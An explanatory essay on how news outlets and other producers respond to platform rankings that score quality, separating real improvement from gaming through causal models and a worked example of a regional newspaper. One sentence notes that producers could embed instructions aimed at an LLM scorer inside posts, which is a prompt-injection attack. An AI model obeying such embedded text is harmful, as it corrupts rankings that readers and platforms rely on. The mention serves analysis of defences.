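# Telling real improvement from gaming when content producers adapt to quality rankings

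## How ranking by quality changes what producers make

Feeds, search engines and news apps hold far more content than anyone can read, so their software scores every item and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top of the screen. On most large platforms, the score is mainly a forecast of engagement (clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent). Some researchers and a few platforms have tried adding a measure of how good the content is, by standards from the social sciences such as civility, sourcing or balance. Construct-based ranking means ordering content partly by such measures instead of by predicted engagement alone.

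Producers are the people and organisations whose content a platform ranks, such as news outlets, video creators, politicians and commenters. A high position brings them readers, and readers bring money, votes or status, so producers have a reason to find out what the ranking formula favours and supply it. If it favours good sourcing, some outlets may source their stories better, while others may learn which features the software counts as signs of good sourcing and add those without improving the sourcing itself. Measured quality goes up in both cases, and a platform that relies only on its own measurements cannot easily tell which has happened.

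### From predicted behaviour to a single number

Most recommender systems predict several things a user might do with an item, multiply each prediction by a weight, and add up the results. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, give the formula that leaked documents attribute to TikTok:

P(like) · w_like + P(comment) · w_comment + E[playtime] · w_playtime + P(play) · w_play

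P is a predicted probability, E is an expected amount and w is a weight. Machine learning models make the predictions. Employees usually set the weights, using user experiments, surveys and their own judgement.

X, formerly Twitter, published the code that ranks its main feed, along with its weights, in August 2026, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Social Media Today, citing Business Insider's reading of the code, reports that a like adds 0.5 points to a post's score, a reply about 5 and a copied link about 20, while a report to the moderators subtracts 234. In an invented example, the system predicts that a user has a 10% chance of liking one post and a 1% chance of replying to it, so the post scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. For a second post, it predicts a 4% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance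 of a report, so that post scores 0.02 + 0.25 − 0.117 = 0.153. The second post ranks higher because the user is more likely to reply to it, even though they are less likely to like it and more likely to report it.

The same result appears in real data. Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. People engage with posts that annoy them, and the formula counts that engagement as interest.

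### Adding a quality to the formula

A platform can't record civility directly, as it can a click. Social scientists call such a property a construct. They define it in theory and then measure it through indicators, which are things an observer can check, such as whether a comment contains an insult. To rank by a quality construct, a platform needs a definition, a list of indicators, a rater or software to apply them, and a weight. The result for each item is its score. If the first invented post above has a civility score of 0.9 out of 1, the second has 0.3, and the platform gives civility a weight of 0.2, the totals become 0.28 and 0.213, and the first post now ranks above the second.

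Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, carried out most of this procedure in the open. A "societal objective function" is their term for a social-science construct turned into something a ranking algorithm can optimise. They started from a scale of anti-democratic attitudes that political scientists had already tested on more than 32,000 people. It has eight variables:

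- partisan animosity, meaning dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election
- approval of violence against the other side
- readiness to vote for candidates who would break democratic rules
- resistance to the two parties working together
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to have close friends in the other party
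- doubt about facts that suit the other party's view of the world

The scale measures people, but a feed consists of posts, so Jia and colleagues asked how far each post would promote each attitude in its audience. Two of them wrote a codebook and rated 405 political Facebook posts from 1 to 3 on each variable, giving each post a total score from 8 to 24, with higher numbers worse. For partisan animosity, the codebook names two indicators, partisan name-calling and "emotion or exaggeration". A post gets a 1 if it has neither, a 2 if it has one, and a 3 if it has both. The two raters agreed closely (Krippendorff's α was .895, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team then put the same codebook into prompts for the language model GPT-4, whose total scores on 200 held-out posts correlated at .75 with the human ones.

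An experiment with 1,380 American partisans tested whether the score was useful. About 200 saw no feed, and the rest were given a mock feed of 60 posts, ordered or filtered in different ways. Readers of a version that put the worst-scoring posts at the bottom were about five points less hostile to the other party, on a 101-point scale, than readers of a feed ranked by engagement. That difference is a quarter of a standard deviation. A second experiment with 558 people found the same effect when GPT-4 did the scoring. Time spent on the feed did not fall.

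A plain chronological feed lowered hostility just as much as ranking by the construct, so the benefit may come mostly from dropping engagement ranking. Support for undemocratic practices did not change. The posts were a fixed set from January 2023, written by people who did not know they would be scored. The experiments, like later work on live platforms such as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, test how a better order affects readers, but they cannot test what happens once the people writing posts know the codebook.

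The codebook's rule for "support for undemocratic practices" suggests how producers might adapt. It has three indicators: the support itself, name-calling, and emotion or exaggeration. A post gets a 1 if it has none of them, a 2 if it lacks the support but has either of the others, and a 3 if it has all three. A calm, polite post arguing that the losing party should ignore an election result fits none of these descriptions, so GPT-4 would have to score it without a rule that covers it. A politician who wanted a better score could reasonably begin by removing the insults and leaving the argument alone. Rewording a post this way is easier than the cruder attacks Jia and colleagues warn of, such as including instructions to the language model in a post, and it breaks no rule.

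A second set of ready-made scores came from Perspective, a service by Google's Jigsaw unit, best known for rating how toxic a comment is. It also offers "bridging attributes", meant to pick out comments that help people talk across a divide. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) reprints Jigsaw's definitions, including those of affinity, compassion, curiosity, nuance, personal story and reasoning. Curiosity, for instance, is an attempt to clarify something or ask a follow-up question to understand another person or idea better. Perspective still runs in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as the service's last day and offers no help with moving to a replacement. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure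 for research.

Scores of this type can change how readers perceive a discussion. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) found that readers considered the comments under political articles more respectful, informative, trustworthy and interesting when constructive or curious ones came first. Under an article about dining, only informativeness improved. Ranking by personal stories did not improve how readers perceived the political discussions. Here too, the study only reordered existing comments.

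### Producers respond to weights

The best-known evidence that producers adapt comes from Facebook, which changed its engagement weights in 2018 to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, warned Facebook that the change was helping divisive content spread and so encouraging people to make more of it. Leaked company documents quoted by Milli and colleagues describe research in the European Union in which political parties felt that the new algorithm "has forced them to skew negative in their communications on Facebook". According to the documents, this led the parties into more extreme policy positions.

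In the other episode, Facebook introduced emoji reactions and gave each one, including the angry face, five times the weight of an ordinary like. Internal evidence later linked the high weight on anger to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

More toxic content in the feed could mean that producers wrote more of it, or only that the formula showed more of what they were already writing. Milli and colleagues do not distinguish between the two in their summary. The parties' testimony is more useful here because it is about production. But the parties were describing their own behavior, and a party that has turned nasty may prefer to blame an algorithm. Still, the parties and Peretti complained of the same pressure, even though their businesses were quite different.

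A less political example is YouTube, which in 2012 changed its main business target from the number of views to the time people spent watching. *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022) notes that this encouraged longer videos. Trade publications now advise producers on how to adapt. Soon after X published its weights, Social Media Today told brands to maximise reach by aiming for posts whose links people copy and pass on. X seems to expect producers to adapt. It released the weights but, according to Business Standard, withheld the systems that use its language model Grok to judge whether a post may break the rules, so that bad actors could not use the information to get round them.

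Milli and colleagues also model this adaptation mathematically, with two producers competing for one user. The predicted response to each producer's item is the sum of four parts: the item's true value to the user, a bias particular to the behaviour (people click on things they do not value), random error, and the effort the producer puts into provoking that behaviour. The cost of this effort varies by behaviour. At equilibrium, where neither producer gains by changing course, the effort put into each behaviour is proportional to its weight divided by the cost of manipulating it. Producers therefore work hardest on behaviours that are heavily weighted and easy to manipulate. Because both put in the same effort, the efforts cancel and the user sees the items in the same order as if neither had tried, but both producers still bear the cost.

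This pessimistic conclusion comes partly from the model's assumption that each item's true value is fixed. Producers in the model can improve an article's headline but not the article itself, so any response to the weights is manipulation by construction.

### Goodhart's law and the case for incentives

The standard objection to ranking by quality scores is Goodhart's law, the principle that once a measure becomes a target, people's efforts to hit it make it a worse measure. The Facebook episodes can easily be read as examples of it.

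But Goodhart's law predicts only that the measure will fail, not whether the content will improve. Imagine ten news sites, three of which link to the documents behind their stories. Those three are the careful ones, so a score that counts links is a fair guide to care. A platform starts ranking by the score, and soon all ten sites have links, so the score no longer helps tell which site is better. The other seven may have pasted in links to documents that nobody on the staff had opened, or they may have started getting the documents and reading them. The law fits both cases, although in the second the measure failed because the sites got better.

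People who want to change rankings often hope that producers will respond by making better content. Aviv Ovadya, who has developed the idea of bridging-based ranking partly with Luke Thorburn, argues that attention can be turned into money, power and status, so whatever decides who gets attention also decides which politicians, journalists and entertainers succeed. He calls recommendation systems "a reward structure for society" and suggests that their influence on what people produce may matter more than their influence on what people see. Ranking by engagement rewards sensation and division because they hold attention. Bridging-based ranking would reward content that gets a positive response from people who normally disagree. Of two articles on immigration, it would favour the one that helps each side understand the other, even if the other article kept users ranting for longer.

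He rejects two popular alternatives for the same reason. A chronological feed is also a ranking, and it rewards whoever posts most. Letting each user pick an algorithm may improve that user's feed, but it probably leaves journalists and politicians with the incentives they have now. He also expects a bridging system to need less moderation, because people will write less hateful material when it no longer gets them an audience. On this view, the new ranking is meant to change what producers make, so it would fail if they carried on as before.

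Ovadya offers less evidence on whether producers would adapt in the way he hopes. One of his working examples is Twitter's Birdwatch, which let users attach notes to misleading tweets and took account of whether the people who rated a note helpful seemed to come from different perspectives. It shows that a system can pick out content both sides accept, but not that anyone started to write differently. The Facebook documents supply only part of the missing evidence. If parties turned negative because a formula rewarded it, then formulas can change what parties do, presumably in more than one direction. But going negative takes no pretence, because the weight on anger rewarded posts that made people angry. A weight on a sourcing score rewards a classifier's verdict, which producers may be able to get without improving their sourcing.

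### The three responses at one news site

Suppose a regional news site, the *Eastport Courier*, gets most of its readers through a platform that has just added a sourcing score to its ranking. The score comes from a classifier that looks for named people, quotations, links to documents and phrases such as "according to the contract". The *Courier* has been covering the town council's new deal with a school bus company, relying so far on the council's press releases.

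The editor might tell the reporter to get the contract, call the company and find someone outside the council who understands bus tenders. The reporter does so and discovers that the press release had the price wrong. The published story names three people, links to the contract and gives the right price. A response to the ranking is improvement when it raises the quality itself, as this one does by changing the reporting behind the story and not just the page.

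Or the editor might leave the reporting as it was and change only the text. The article now calls the press release "documents seen by the *Courier*", links to the council's home page, and attributes to a named spokesman a quotation that the reporter copied from the company's website. It has every feature the classifier measures, but the price it reports is still wrong. Gaming is a response that raises the score without raising the quality, and mimicry is the form of gaming that copies the visible signs of good work.

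A third response is avoidance, which involves no pretence. Contract stories are slow and risky to source, so the *Courier* drops the one about the bus deal and runs more festival listings and timetable changes, which come with a named source. If it mentions the deal, it says only that "questions remain", which nobody can check. Avoidance escapes the measurement because every item the site still publishes may be well sourced, even though the town learns nothing about the contract.

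The three terms describe responses, not outlets, so one newsroom can produce all three in a week. If an editor requires every story to link to a document, one reporter might go to the town hall for the contract, another might paste in the first search result, and a third might write about something else.

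## What makes a change an improvement and not gaming

The *Courier*'s three responses are easy to tell apart because the example includes what the reporter did. In a harder case, the editor cares only about the site's place in the feed and tells the reporter to add a link to the contract. The reporter downloads it, skims it for a page to link to, and happens to notice that the price in the press release is wrong. The published story is correct, although nobody set out to correct it. Whether this counts as improvement depends on whether we judge by what the editor wanted, how the newsroom worked, or how the story turned out.

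*The Algorithm Game*, by the legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), defines gaming in a way that fits any scoring system, including those for credit and university admission. The definition matches the one already applied to the *Courier*, but also requires the change in behaviour to be purposeful. In the paper's example, an algorithm estimates a man's health from indicators, which the paper calls "proxies": his food purchases and the data from his Fitbit, a wearable activity tracker. If he starts to exercise and eat well, the estimate rises and so does his health, so he is not gaming. He is gaming if he buys carrots he never eats and puts the Fitbit on his dog while he watches television, because the estimate rises without any improvement in his health.

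Bambauer and Zarsky allow that even the second man might get slightly healthier, but they still count him as gaming because any gain in his health is trivial next to the gain in the estimate. A change to content can likewise help readers slightly and still be gaming. A pasted link to the council's home page may help one reader in a thousand find the contract, but it raises the sourcing score as if the reporter had read the contract.

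### The causal definition

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) formalizes this distinction. In one part of the model, a producer starts with features x, such as the number of documents it links to or the hours its reporters spend checking, and knows the scoring rule f. It picks the change that maximizes its score minus the cost of the change, and ends up with features Δ(x, f).

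The rest of the model describes what the change does to quality, which they call Y. It is a causal model, meaning a list of equations that give, for each variable, the other variables that determine it. Miller and colleagues treat the producer's response as an intervention. They overwrite the equations for the features the producer changed, hold those features at their new values, and recalculate whatever depends on them. If quality depends on them, it moves, and otherwise it stays where it was. The improvement that a rule brings about is then

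I(f) = E[Y after X := Δ(x, f)] − E[Y]

X stands for the features in general and x for one producer's starting values. The sign := marks the intervention that sets the features to their new values. E is the average over all producers. The first term is the average quality of the content once every producer has responded to the rule, and the second is the average quality if none had. Miller and colleagues say that the rule incentivises improvement when I(f) is above zero and gaming when it is zero or below.

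The subtraction compares the same producers with and without the rule, not this year with last year. If a reader's bequest lets the *Courier* hire two more reporters in the month the ranking changes, the resulting gain in accuracy doesn't count toward I(f), because it would have happened without the rule. If an advertising slump makes every newsroom less accurate, but would have made them even less accurate without the rule, I(f) is positive even though accuracy fell. In the Milli, Pierson and Garg model of engagement weights, each item's true value is fixed, so I(f) is always zero.

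A feature is causal if changing it changes the quality. Correlation is not enough to identify a causal feature, as Miller and colleagues show with a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, so that applicants who respond to the rule gain skill. But skilled engineers may simply enjoy contributing, in which case the rule produces more contributions and no more skill. The company's records could look the same either way. Links to documents raise the same doubt. Having to supply a link may lead a reporter to read the document, or reporters who read documents may just like to link to them.

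I(f) is also an average, so it can be positive while some producers get worse. If eight small sites each gain 5 points of accuracy and two large ones each lose 10, the average gain over the ten sites is 2 points. But if the large sites have 80% of the readers, the accuracy of what the average reader sees falls by 7 points. Miller and colleagues also define I(f; x), which measures the average improvement among producers that start with the same features. It would show the losses here if the large sites differed from the small ones on some feature in the model. It still wouldn't show that one site got worse among others that started with the same features.

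### One reward and three results

Miller and colleagues give an example in which asking whether a ranking rule rewards causal features is a poor test of the rule. Their example uses only letters, but it can be applied to a news site. X is how thoroughly the site checks its sources, Y is the accuracy of its stories, and Z is its visible sourcing, such as links and named people. Accuracy equals checking plus random variation, and visible sourcing equals accuracy plus more random variation. Accurate sites therefore tend to look well sourced, but making a site look better sourced does not make it more accurate. The platform rewards only Z.

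The site can change its checking by an amount a and its visible sourcing by an amount b. The cost of doing so is

½ (C11·a² + 2·C12·a·b + C22·b²)

C11 and C22 set the cost of changing each feature by itself, and C12 sets how the two interact. If C12 is negative, doing more of both costs less than the sum of the separate costs. If it is positive, doing more of both costs more than that sum, and a site can save money by doing more of one and less of the other. To simplify the algebra, Miller and colleagues require C11·C22 − C12² (the determinant of the cost matrix C) to equal 1. The site's most profitable response is then to change its checking by −C12 and its visible sourcing by C11. Accuracy changes by the same amount as checking, so I(f) = −C12.

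With C11 set to 1, three values of C12 give these results:

| C12 | C22 | Change in checking (X) | Change in visible sourcing (Z) | Change in accuracy (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.25 | +0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| +0.5 | 1.25 | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |

The negative value might describe a newsroom where reporters add their own links, since a reporter who has fetched the contract to check a price already has the document to link to. Raising visible sourcing by 1 without any more checking would cost this site 0.625, while raising it along with half a unit of checking costs only 0.5, so the site checks more because it then looks good at lower cost. At zero, checking and linking are separate jobs, with a web editor adding links in the evening while the reporters carry on as before. The positive value fits a newsroom where the same overworked people do both, and each hour they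 spend formatting citations leaves them an hour less to phone the bus company.

The sourcing score rises by exactly 1 in all three newsrooms, and each spends exactly 0.5 to raise it. A platform that knew both numbers still could not tell which newsroom had become more accurate. The differences matter, since half a unit is about a third of a standard deviation in accuracy between sites. So a rule that rewards a purely cosmetic feature can improve journalism if the cheapest way to get the feature is to do better work. A separate group of models covers how effort and cost decide this in general.

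### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Suppose experts have fact-checked a platform's archive of ten thousand articles, and the articles that link to documents are more accurate. The platform cannot tell from this alone whether linking improves accuracy. Working out which of two related variables affects the other is part of what statisticians call causal discovery, and it usually requires changing one variable and watching the other.

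Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule with I(f) above zero is at least as hard as finding the directions of cause and effect in the model. They imagine a machine that takes in the data and the cost of changing each feature, then returns a rule that brings improvement or reports failure if no such rule exists. Suppose we give it the archive, name accuracy as the quality to raise, and set the costs so that producers can change their links for free but would lose more than any score is worth by changing anything else. If links affect accuracy, some rule will work, and the machine must return one. If accuracy affects links, changing links cannot change accuracy, so the machine must report failure. The result therefore shows the direction of the effect. Running the machine once for each pair of directly connected variables finds every direction in the model.

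The proof assumes that whenever one variable affects another, some change to the first raises the second on average. Miller and colleagues show that this holds for a large family of models, in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise, but it can fail in others. For example, a bigger budget for investigations might make a newsroom's successes better and its mistakes worse by the same amount. No change to the budget would then raise average quality, so the machine would report failure even though the budget does affect quality.

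Good incentives are still possible under this result, which Miller and colleagues say is not a hardness result in itself. A platform can get causal knowledge by running an experiment, or from people who know how newsrooms work. It could also choose a good rule by luck, but it couldn't know that it had. The theorem mainly rules out the shortcut of finding the features that best predict quality in a large archive and rewarding those, because a feature can predict quality very well among producers who have no reason to fake it, but may stop doing so once it is rewarded.

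Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* for scoring causal features wherever possible. Their example is a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Income may directly affect repayment, while education may only correlate with repayment because both depend on family background. They prove that under certain conditions, a rule that uses only causal features makes no errors once people have responded to it. The rule sets a demanding standard, and people whose outcome was in doubt change enough to meet it, which makes the rule's prediction about them correct. A rule that also uses non-causal features gives people a reason to put effort into changes that don't improve the outcome.

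That seems to conflict with the first row of the table, where rewarding a non-causal feature worked well. But the proof by Góis and colleagues assumes that changing two features never takes less effort than changing one of them, which rules out the saving that led the first newsroom to check more. The proof also requires that everyone whose outcome is in doubt can reach a clearly good one with limited effort, and that the reward is large enough for them to try. A newsroom of two people may not be able to afford what the standard demands. Góis and colleagues tested the theory only on synthetic data.

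### Improvement for the sake of rank

In the untidy version of the bus story, the *Courier* became more accurate because its editor wanted more traffic. Some readers may feel that this should not count. The argument that it should has three premises:

1. The aim of ranking by quality is better content for readers.
2. The producer's response to the ranking made the content better.
3. Whether the content got better does not depend on why the producer changed it.

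If all three are true, the ranking has succeeded, even if the producer cared only about rank. In the model of Miller and colleagues, producers weigh the score against the cost of changing and give no weight to quality, so any improvement that I(f) measures was made for the score. Bambauer and Zarsky reach the same conclusion about the man with the Fitbit, who is healthier even though he took up exercise because an algorithm was tracking him.

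A platform may not share the aim in the first premise and may care more about whether its scores are accurate. In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) criticize earlier research for conflating the fact that quality can change with the wish that it should improve. Any change, even an improvement, is a problem for prediction, because a model trained on the old data may misjudge the new. An engineer who sees a score lose its predictive power therefore cannot conclude that producers are gaming it, as with the ten sites that all added links. This gives a platform a reason to state its aim, but it is no objection to the argument when the aim is better content.

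A harder objection to the first premise is that readers usually see many items, and a set of items can get worse while each item in it gets better. Suppose every outlet in the county learns that the classifier favours three named sources and a linked document. Their ordinary news stories improve. But the outlets now have little reason to publish a report that relies on an anonymous nurse, or a first-hand account with nothing to link to, and people who follow several outlets find the same kind of article in each. I(f) averages quality producer by producer, so it does not measure this loss of variety. The premise is therefore too simple if "better content" means better items. A platform that accepts the argument would also have to measure variety separately, as a quality of the whole feed.

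The second premise, that the content got better, may fail because rewards can crowd out the motives people already had. A reporter who used to check figures out of professional pride may start checking them for the score, and stop checking whatever the classifier cannot read, such as the captions inside a chart. Miller and colleagues cite Gubler, Larkin and Pierce (2016), on crowding out, as evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not make them more productive. Punctuality at work is very different from accuracy in news, so the example shows that the danger is real but not how large it would be for news.

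If crowding out does happen, though, it lowers quality somewhere in the producer's output. That is a reason to measure Y across everything the producer makes, including unscored work, but not to dismiss a gain that remains after such a measurement. The third newsroom in the table would also show accuracy falling as its score rises, but without any change of motive. Its reporters may be as proud of their work as ever but have less time for it.

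A gain may also end when the reward does, but it can still have been a real improvement. If the platform drops its sourcing score after a year and the *Courier* goes back to rewriting press releases, its readers still had a year of better stories. But crowding out can leave quality lower than it was before the reward. Suppose 70% of a site's stories are accurate before the reward, 80% during the year it lasts, and 60% for the next three years, after which the site recovers. Readers got one year at 10 points above the old level and three years at 10 points below it, so they would have been better off without the reward. Other changes, such as a reporter's new contacts at the town hall, could outlast the reward. I(f) doesn't specify a time period, so anyone who uses it has to decide how long to keep measuring.

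The third premise, that motive makes no difference to whether content got better, is the safest of the three for qualities such as accuracy. A reported price is right or wrong whatever the editor's motive. The premise is less obvious for civility, since some would say that insincere politeness isn't really civil. Motive also helps predict what a site will do later. A site that checks its facts only to rank higher will probably stop when someone finds an easier way to get the same score, while a site that would have checked them anyway may not. A platform that could tell the two apart would have good reason to audit the first more often, but no reason to rank its accurate stories lower in the meantime.

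### Who decides what counts as gaming

The definition can sort responses only after someone has chosen the quality Y, and on a platform, the platform normally makes that choice. *From threat to opportunity* (Sax and Wang, 2025) uses an account of proxies from *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) that makes the problem clearer. A system uses data, which are proxies, to predict an outcome for each person. The prediction is a proxy for the true outcome, and that outcome is itself a proxy because the designer chose it in place of an ideal one that was unavailable. For example, a dating app might predict whether two people will go on a date because it cannot observe whether they will be happy together.

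A sourcing score has the same structure. Its classifier uses an article's links and names to predict how a trained assessor would rate the sourcing, and that rating is a proxy for whether readers learn what happened. A site could study the assessors' standards, meet them, and earn higher ratings from any assessor, while its readers knew no more than before. This is improvement if the target Y is the assessor's rating, but gaming if Y is what readers know, even if the site acted in good faith and broke no rule.

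The word "gaming" also carries blame, but people do not blame everyone whose behaviour fits the definition. Bambauer and Zarsky use the word neutrally and argue that nearly everyone games, for motives that range from parasitic to noble. Teenagers take courses for the SAT, an American university admission test, that raise their scores without making them readier for university. People who want a mortgage start using credit cards and paying them off, which makes them look like responsible borrowers without making them more responsible. Few people call this cheating. Bambauer and Zarsky expect similar behaviour to be called cheating more often when people of low status do it, while in people of high status it may be seen as shrewd. They offer this as a fair assumption and do not test it. The same could happen with content, where people might call an unknown blogger a spammer for hiring consultants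 to adapt pages to a classifier, but call it audience strategy when a national newspaper does it.

This argument is older in web search than in social media feeds. Malte Ziewitz, who studied search engine optimisation (SEO) consultants in Britain, describes them in the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Shady Cultures* as a "shadow industry" that helps clients rank higher. Search companies generally tolerate the work, but they penalise sites they decide have gone too far or drop them from their index, and the consultants have to keep guessing where the limit lies. According to Kozlowska's (2021) summary in *Rethinking Gaming*, Ziewitz thinks designers and policymakers should stop simply dividing users into good and bad, and pay attention to the moral judgement that a ranking system forces on everyone it ranks.

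One of Ziewitz's cases is the retailer JC Penney, which the *New York Times* exposed in 2011 for having many irrelevant pages link to its website to make it look more relevant to Google than it was. Google responded by pushing the site far down its results. Under the causal definition, this was gaming, because the links raised the site's rank and did nothing for shoppers. Kozlowska asks where the limit should be, for instance whether trading links is acceptable if paying for them is not, and whether a struggling small business deserves more leniency than a large retailer. A link that tells searchers nothing about the page is gaming whether the site bought it or traded for it, and whether the site is rich or poor. These facts might well affect the separate decision of how severely a search engine should punish the site.

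Ziewitz's point still holds where nobody has said clearly what Y is. Consultants then cannot know whether they are improving a site or gaming the search engine, because the company that decides has not told them and may not have decided. Gillespie (2017) calls the distinctions that search engines draw here "implicitly political", since they have to separate genuine participation from tactical imitations of it. Caitlin Petre and her colleagues criticize platforms more strongly in research described in Rutgers' *Platforms Can't Settle on Appropriate Engagement-Boosting Practices*. They argue that platforms present themselves as neutral umpires and treat those they accuse of gaming as cheats, but set rules that follow their business interests more closely than any coherent idea of manipulation. The researchers call this "platform paternalism", and Petre wants a wider range of content makers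 to have a say in the rules.

Some companies sell help with the gaming they condemn, which Sax and Wang call "gaming-the-system-as-a-service". They describe how FICO, whose credit scores American lenders use, charges consumers for insight into how its scores work, and how the dating app Tinder announced a paid coaching service to help users get more matches, though it later abandoned the plan. This is hard to reconcile with the common claim that companies must keep their formulas secret to prevent gaming. Cofone and Strandburg also doubt that claim. They find that people can game a system in only a narrow range of situations, even when its operator discloses a lot, because much depends on how closely the proxies are tied to what the decision-maker wants and how easily people can alter them.

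*The right to game AI-systems* (van den Boom) goes further and defends gaming itself, proposing that it be recognised as a legitimate form of resistance in insurance, health and welfare. The argument is strongest where a faulty system can deny someone money or treatment, and it applies poorly to news. A claimant who games a bad algorithm may get only what the law already owed them, but when an outlet games a sourcing score, it gains readers who then trust a story with the wrong price in it.

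A recent dispute between Google and European publishers shows how much the choice of definition can matter. In March 2024 Google introduced a policy against "site reputation abuse", known in the industry as parasite SEO. Outside companies publish pages on a well-known site, such as a newspaper's, and the pages rank higher because of the site's reputation. According to Search Engine Land, Google later said that even pages made under the site's own oversight break the rule if the main goal is to exploit the site's ranking signals. Google's rule therefore depends on the purpose of the pages, which the causal definition does not consider.

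The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy in November 2025. Teresa Ribera, the EU's antitrust chief, was concerned that Google was not treating news publishers fairly and that they might be losing important revenue, RTÉ reported. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* replied that the policy exists to protect people from deceptive, low-quality content, and that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim. News Media Europe's *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) answered that the policy existed to protect Google's own ranking systems.

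Reuters' *Alphabet's Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Google, facing a possible fine, stopped applying its manual penalties to results shown in the European Economic Area, and that the Commission said the policy had "unfairly penalised publishers". Google can still rank the affected part of a site separately from the rest, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe*. PPC Land quotes a critic of the EU's position, Lars Lofgren, who had investigated one such business, Forbes Marketplace, and estimated that it made $300 million to $400 million a year from the practice. He accused the EU of defending media companies that "sell out their brands to spam the internet".

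Suppose the *Courier* hosts a partner's page of discount codes, and Y is how useful the page is to someone searching for a discount. Moving the page to the *Courier*'s address does not make it more useful, so raising its rank this way is gaming, whatever the editor intended. If the *Courier*'s staff also test the codes and delete the dead ones, the page does get better, though it could still fail Google's test of purpose if they did this mainly to rank higher. The publishers' argument about revenue concerns a different quality, how much reporting the *Courier* can afford. The discount page may well pay for the reporter who fetched the bus contract, but that does not make the page more useful to someone searching for a discount.

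## When a ranking rule pays for improvement

The three newsrooms in the table above earned the same reward but ended up with different accuracy, because checking and linking took each of them different amounts of effort. A platform has little control over how long the *Courier* takes to get a contract from the town hall, but it does decide how far an hour of that work moves a story up the feed compared with an hour of something easier.

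An editor who cares only about rank will put the staff's hours wherever they add most to the score. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Strategic Classification and Regression Problems*, prove that producers whose costs rise in proportion to their effort put all of it into the activity with the highest gain in score per unit of cost. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, get the same result in a model where changing a feature can also change the quality behind it. Real newsrooms spread their effort more widely. In the example from Miller and colleagues, where each activity becomes more costly the more a site does of it, a site may well do some of each, but its choice still depends on how much each activity adds to the score.

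### An hour of reporting or an hour of padding

Suppose the platform rewards only links to documents. An hour of reporting on the bus contract adds two links, one for each document the reporter finds. An hour of padding, or pasting in links to pages nobody has read, adds four, so the editor who cares only about rank will pad.

The platform then adds a second feature, the number of details in a story that no earlier article or press release contains. Software could estimate this number by comparing the story with an archive. An hour of reporting adds two links and three new details. An hour of padding adds four links but no new details, because the linked pages already exist. If each link counts for 1 point and each new detail for w points, an hour of reporting earns 2 + 3w points and an hour of padding earns 4. Reporting scores higher when w exceeds 2/3. At a weight of 1, it earns 5 points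 to padding's 4.

Now the *Courier* gets a language model that finds plausible documents and writes a sentence to introduce each one, which doubles the yield of padding to eight links an hour. Reporting now scores higher than padding only if w exceeds 2. At the old weight of 1, reporting still earns 5 points, but padding earns 8. The formula now favors padding, even though neither the formula nor the speed of reporting has changed. If padding yields p links an hour, w has to exceed (p − 2)/3, so each extra link an hour raises the necessary weight by a third of a point.

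Language models can speed up reporting too, for example by searching ten years of council minutes. If a model doubled the yield of both reporting and padding, an hour of reporting would earn 4 + 6w and an hour of padding would earn 8, so the weight needed for reporting to match padding would fall back to 2/3. Language models therefore change the incentive only to the extent that they speed up padding more than reporting. They probably do, since a model can write a paragraph of borrowed sourcing in seconds, while a reporter still has to wait two days for the bus company to return a call.

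### When no weights will work

In the example so far, only reporting could produce new details, but a writer can also make them up. Suppose an hour of inventing yields five new details and no links. The editor can now fake the output of an hour of reporting by padding until there are two links and inventing until there are three details. The table shows how long that takes as padding gets faster.

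| Links per hour of padding | Minutes to fake an hour of reporting | Values of w for which reporting wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 + 36 = 66 | between 2/3 and 1 |
| 5 | 24 + 36 = 60 | none (a tie at w = 1) |
| 8 | 15 + 36 = 51 | none |

In the top row, faking takes longer than reporting, and a moderate weight makes reporting the best use of an hour. Too high a weight makes inventing the better choice. In the bottom row, no weight works, because w would have to be above 2 for reporting to beat padding and below 1 for it to beat inventing. A cap on links wouldn't help either. The faked story has as many links and new details as the reported one, so any formula that uses only those two numbers gives both the same score, and the fake takes nine minutes less.

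This test is an instance of a general result by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* In their model, a producer divides a fixed budget of effort among m activities. Effort x_j on activity j adds to feature i at the rate α_ji, so the value of the feature is

F_i = f_i(α_1i·x_1 + α_2i·x_2 + … + α_mi·x_m)

Each f_i rises with effort, though it may rise more slowly as effort grows. The platform sees the features but not the effort, and chooses a rule that turns the features into a score.

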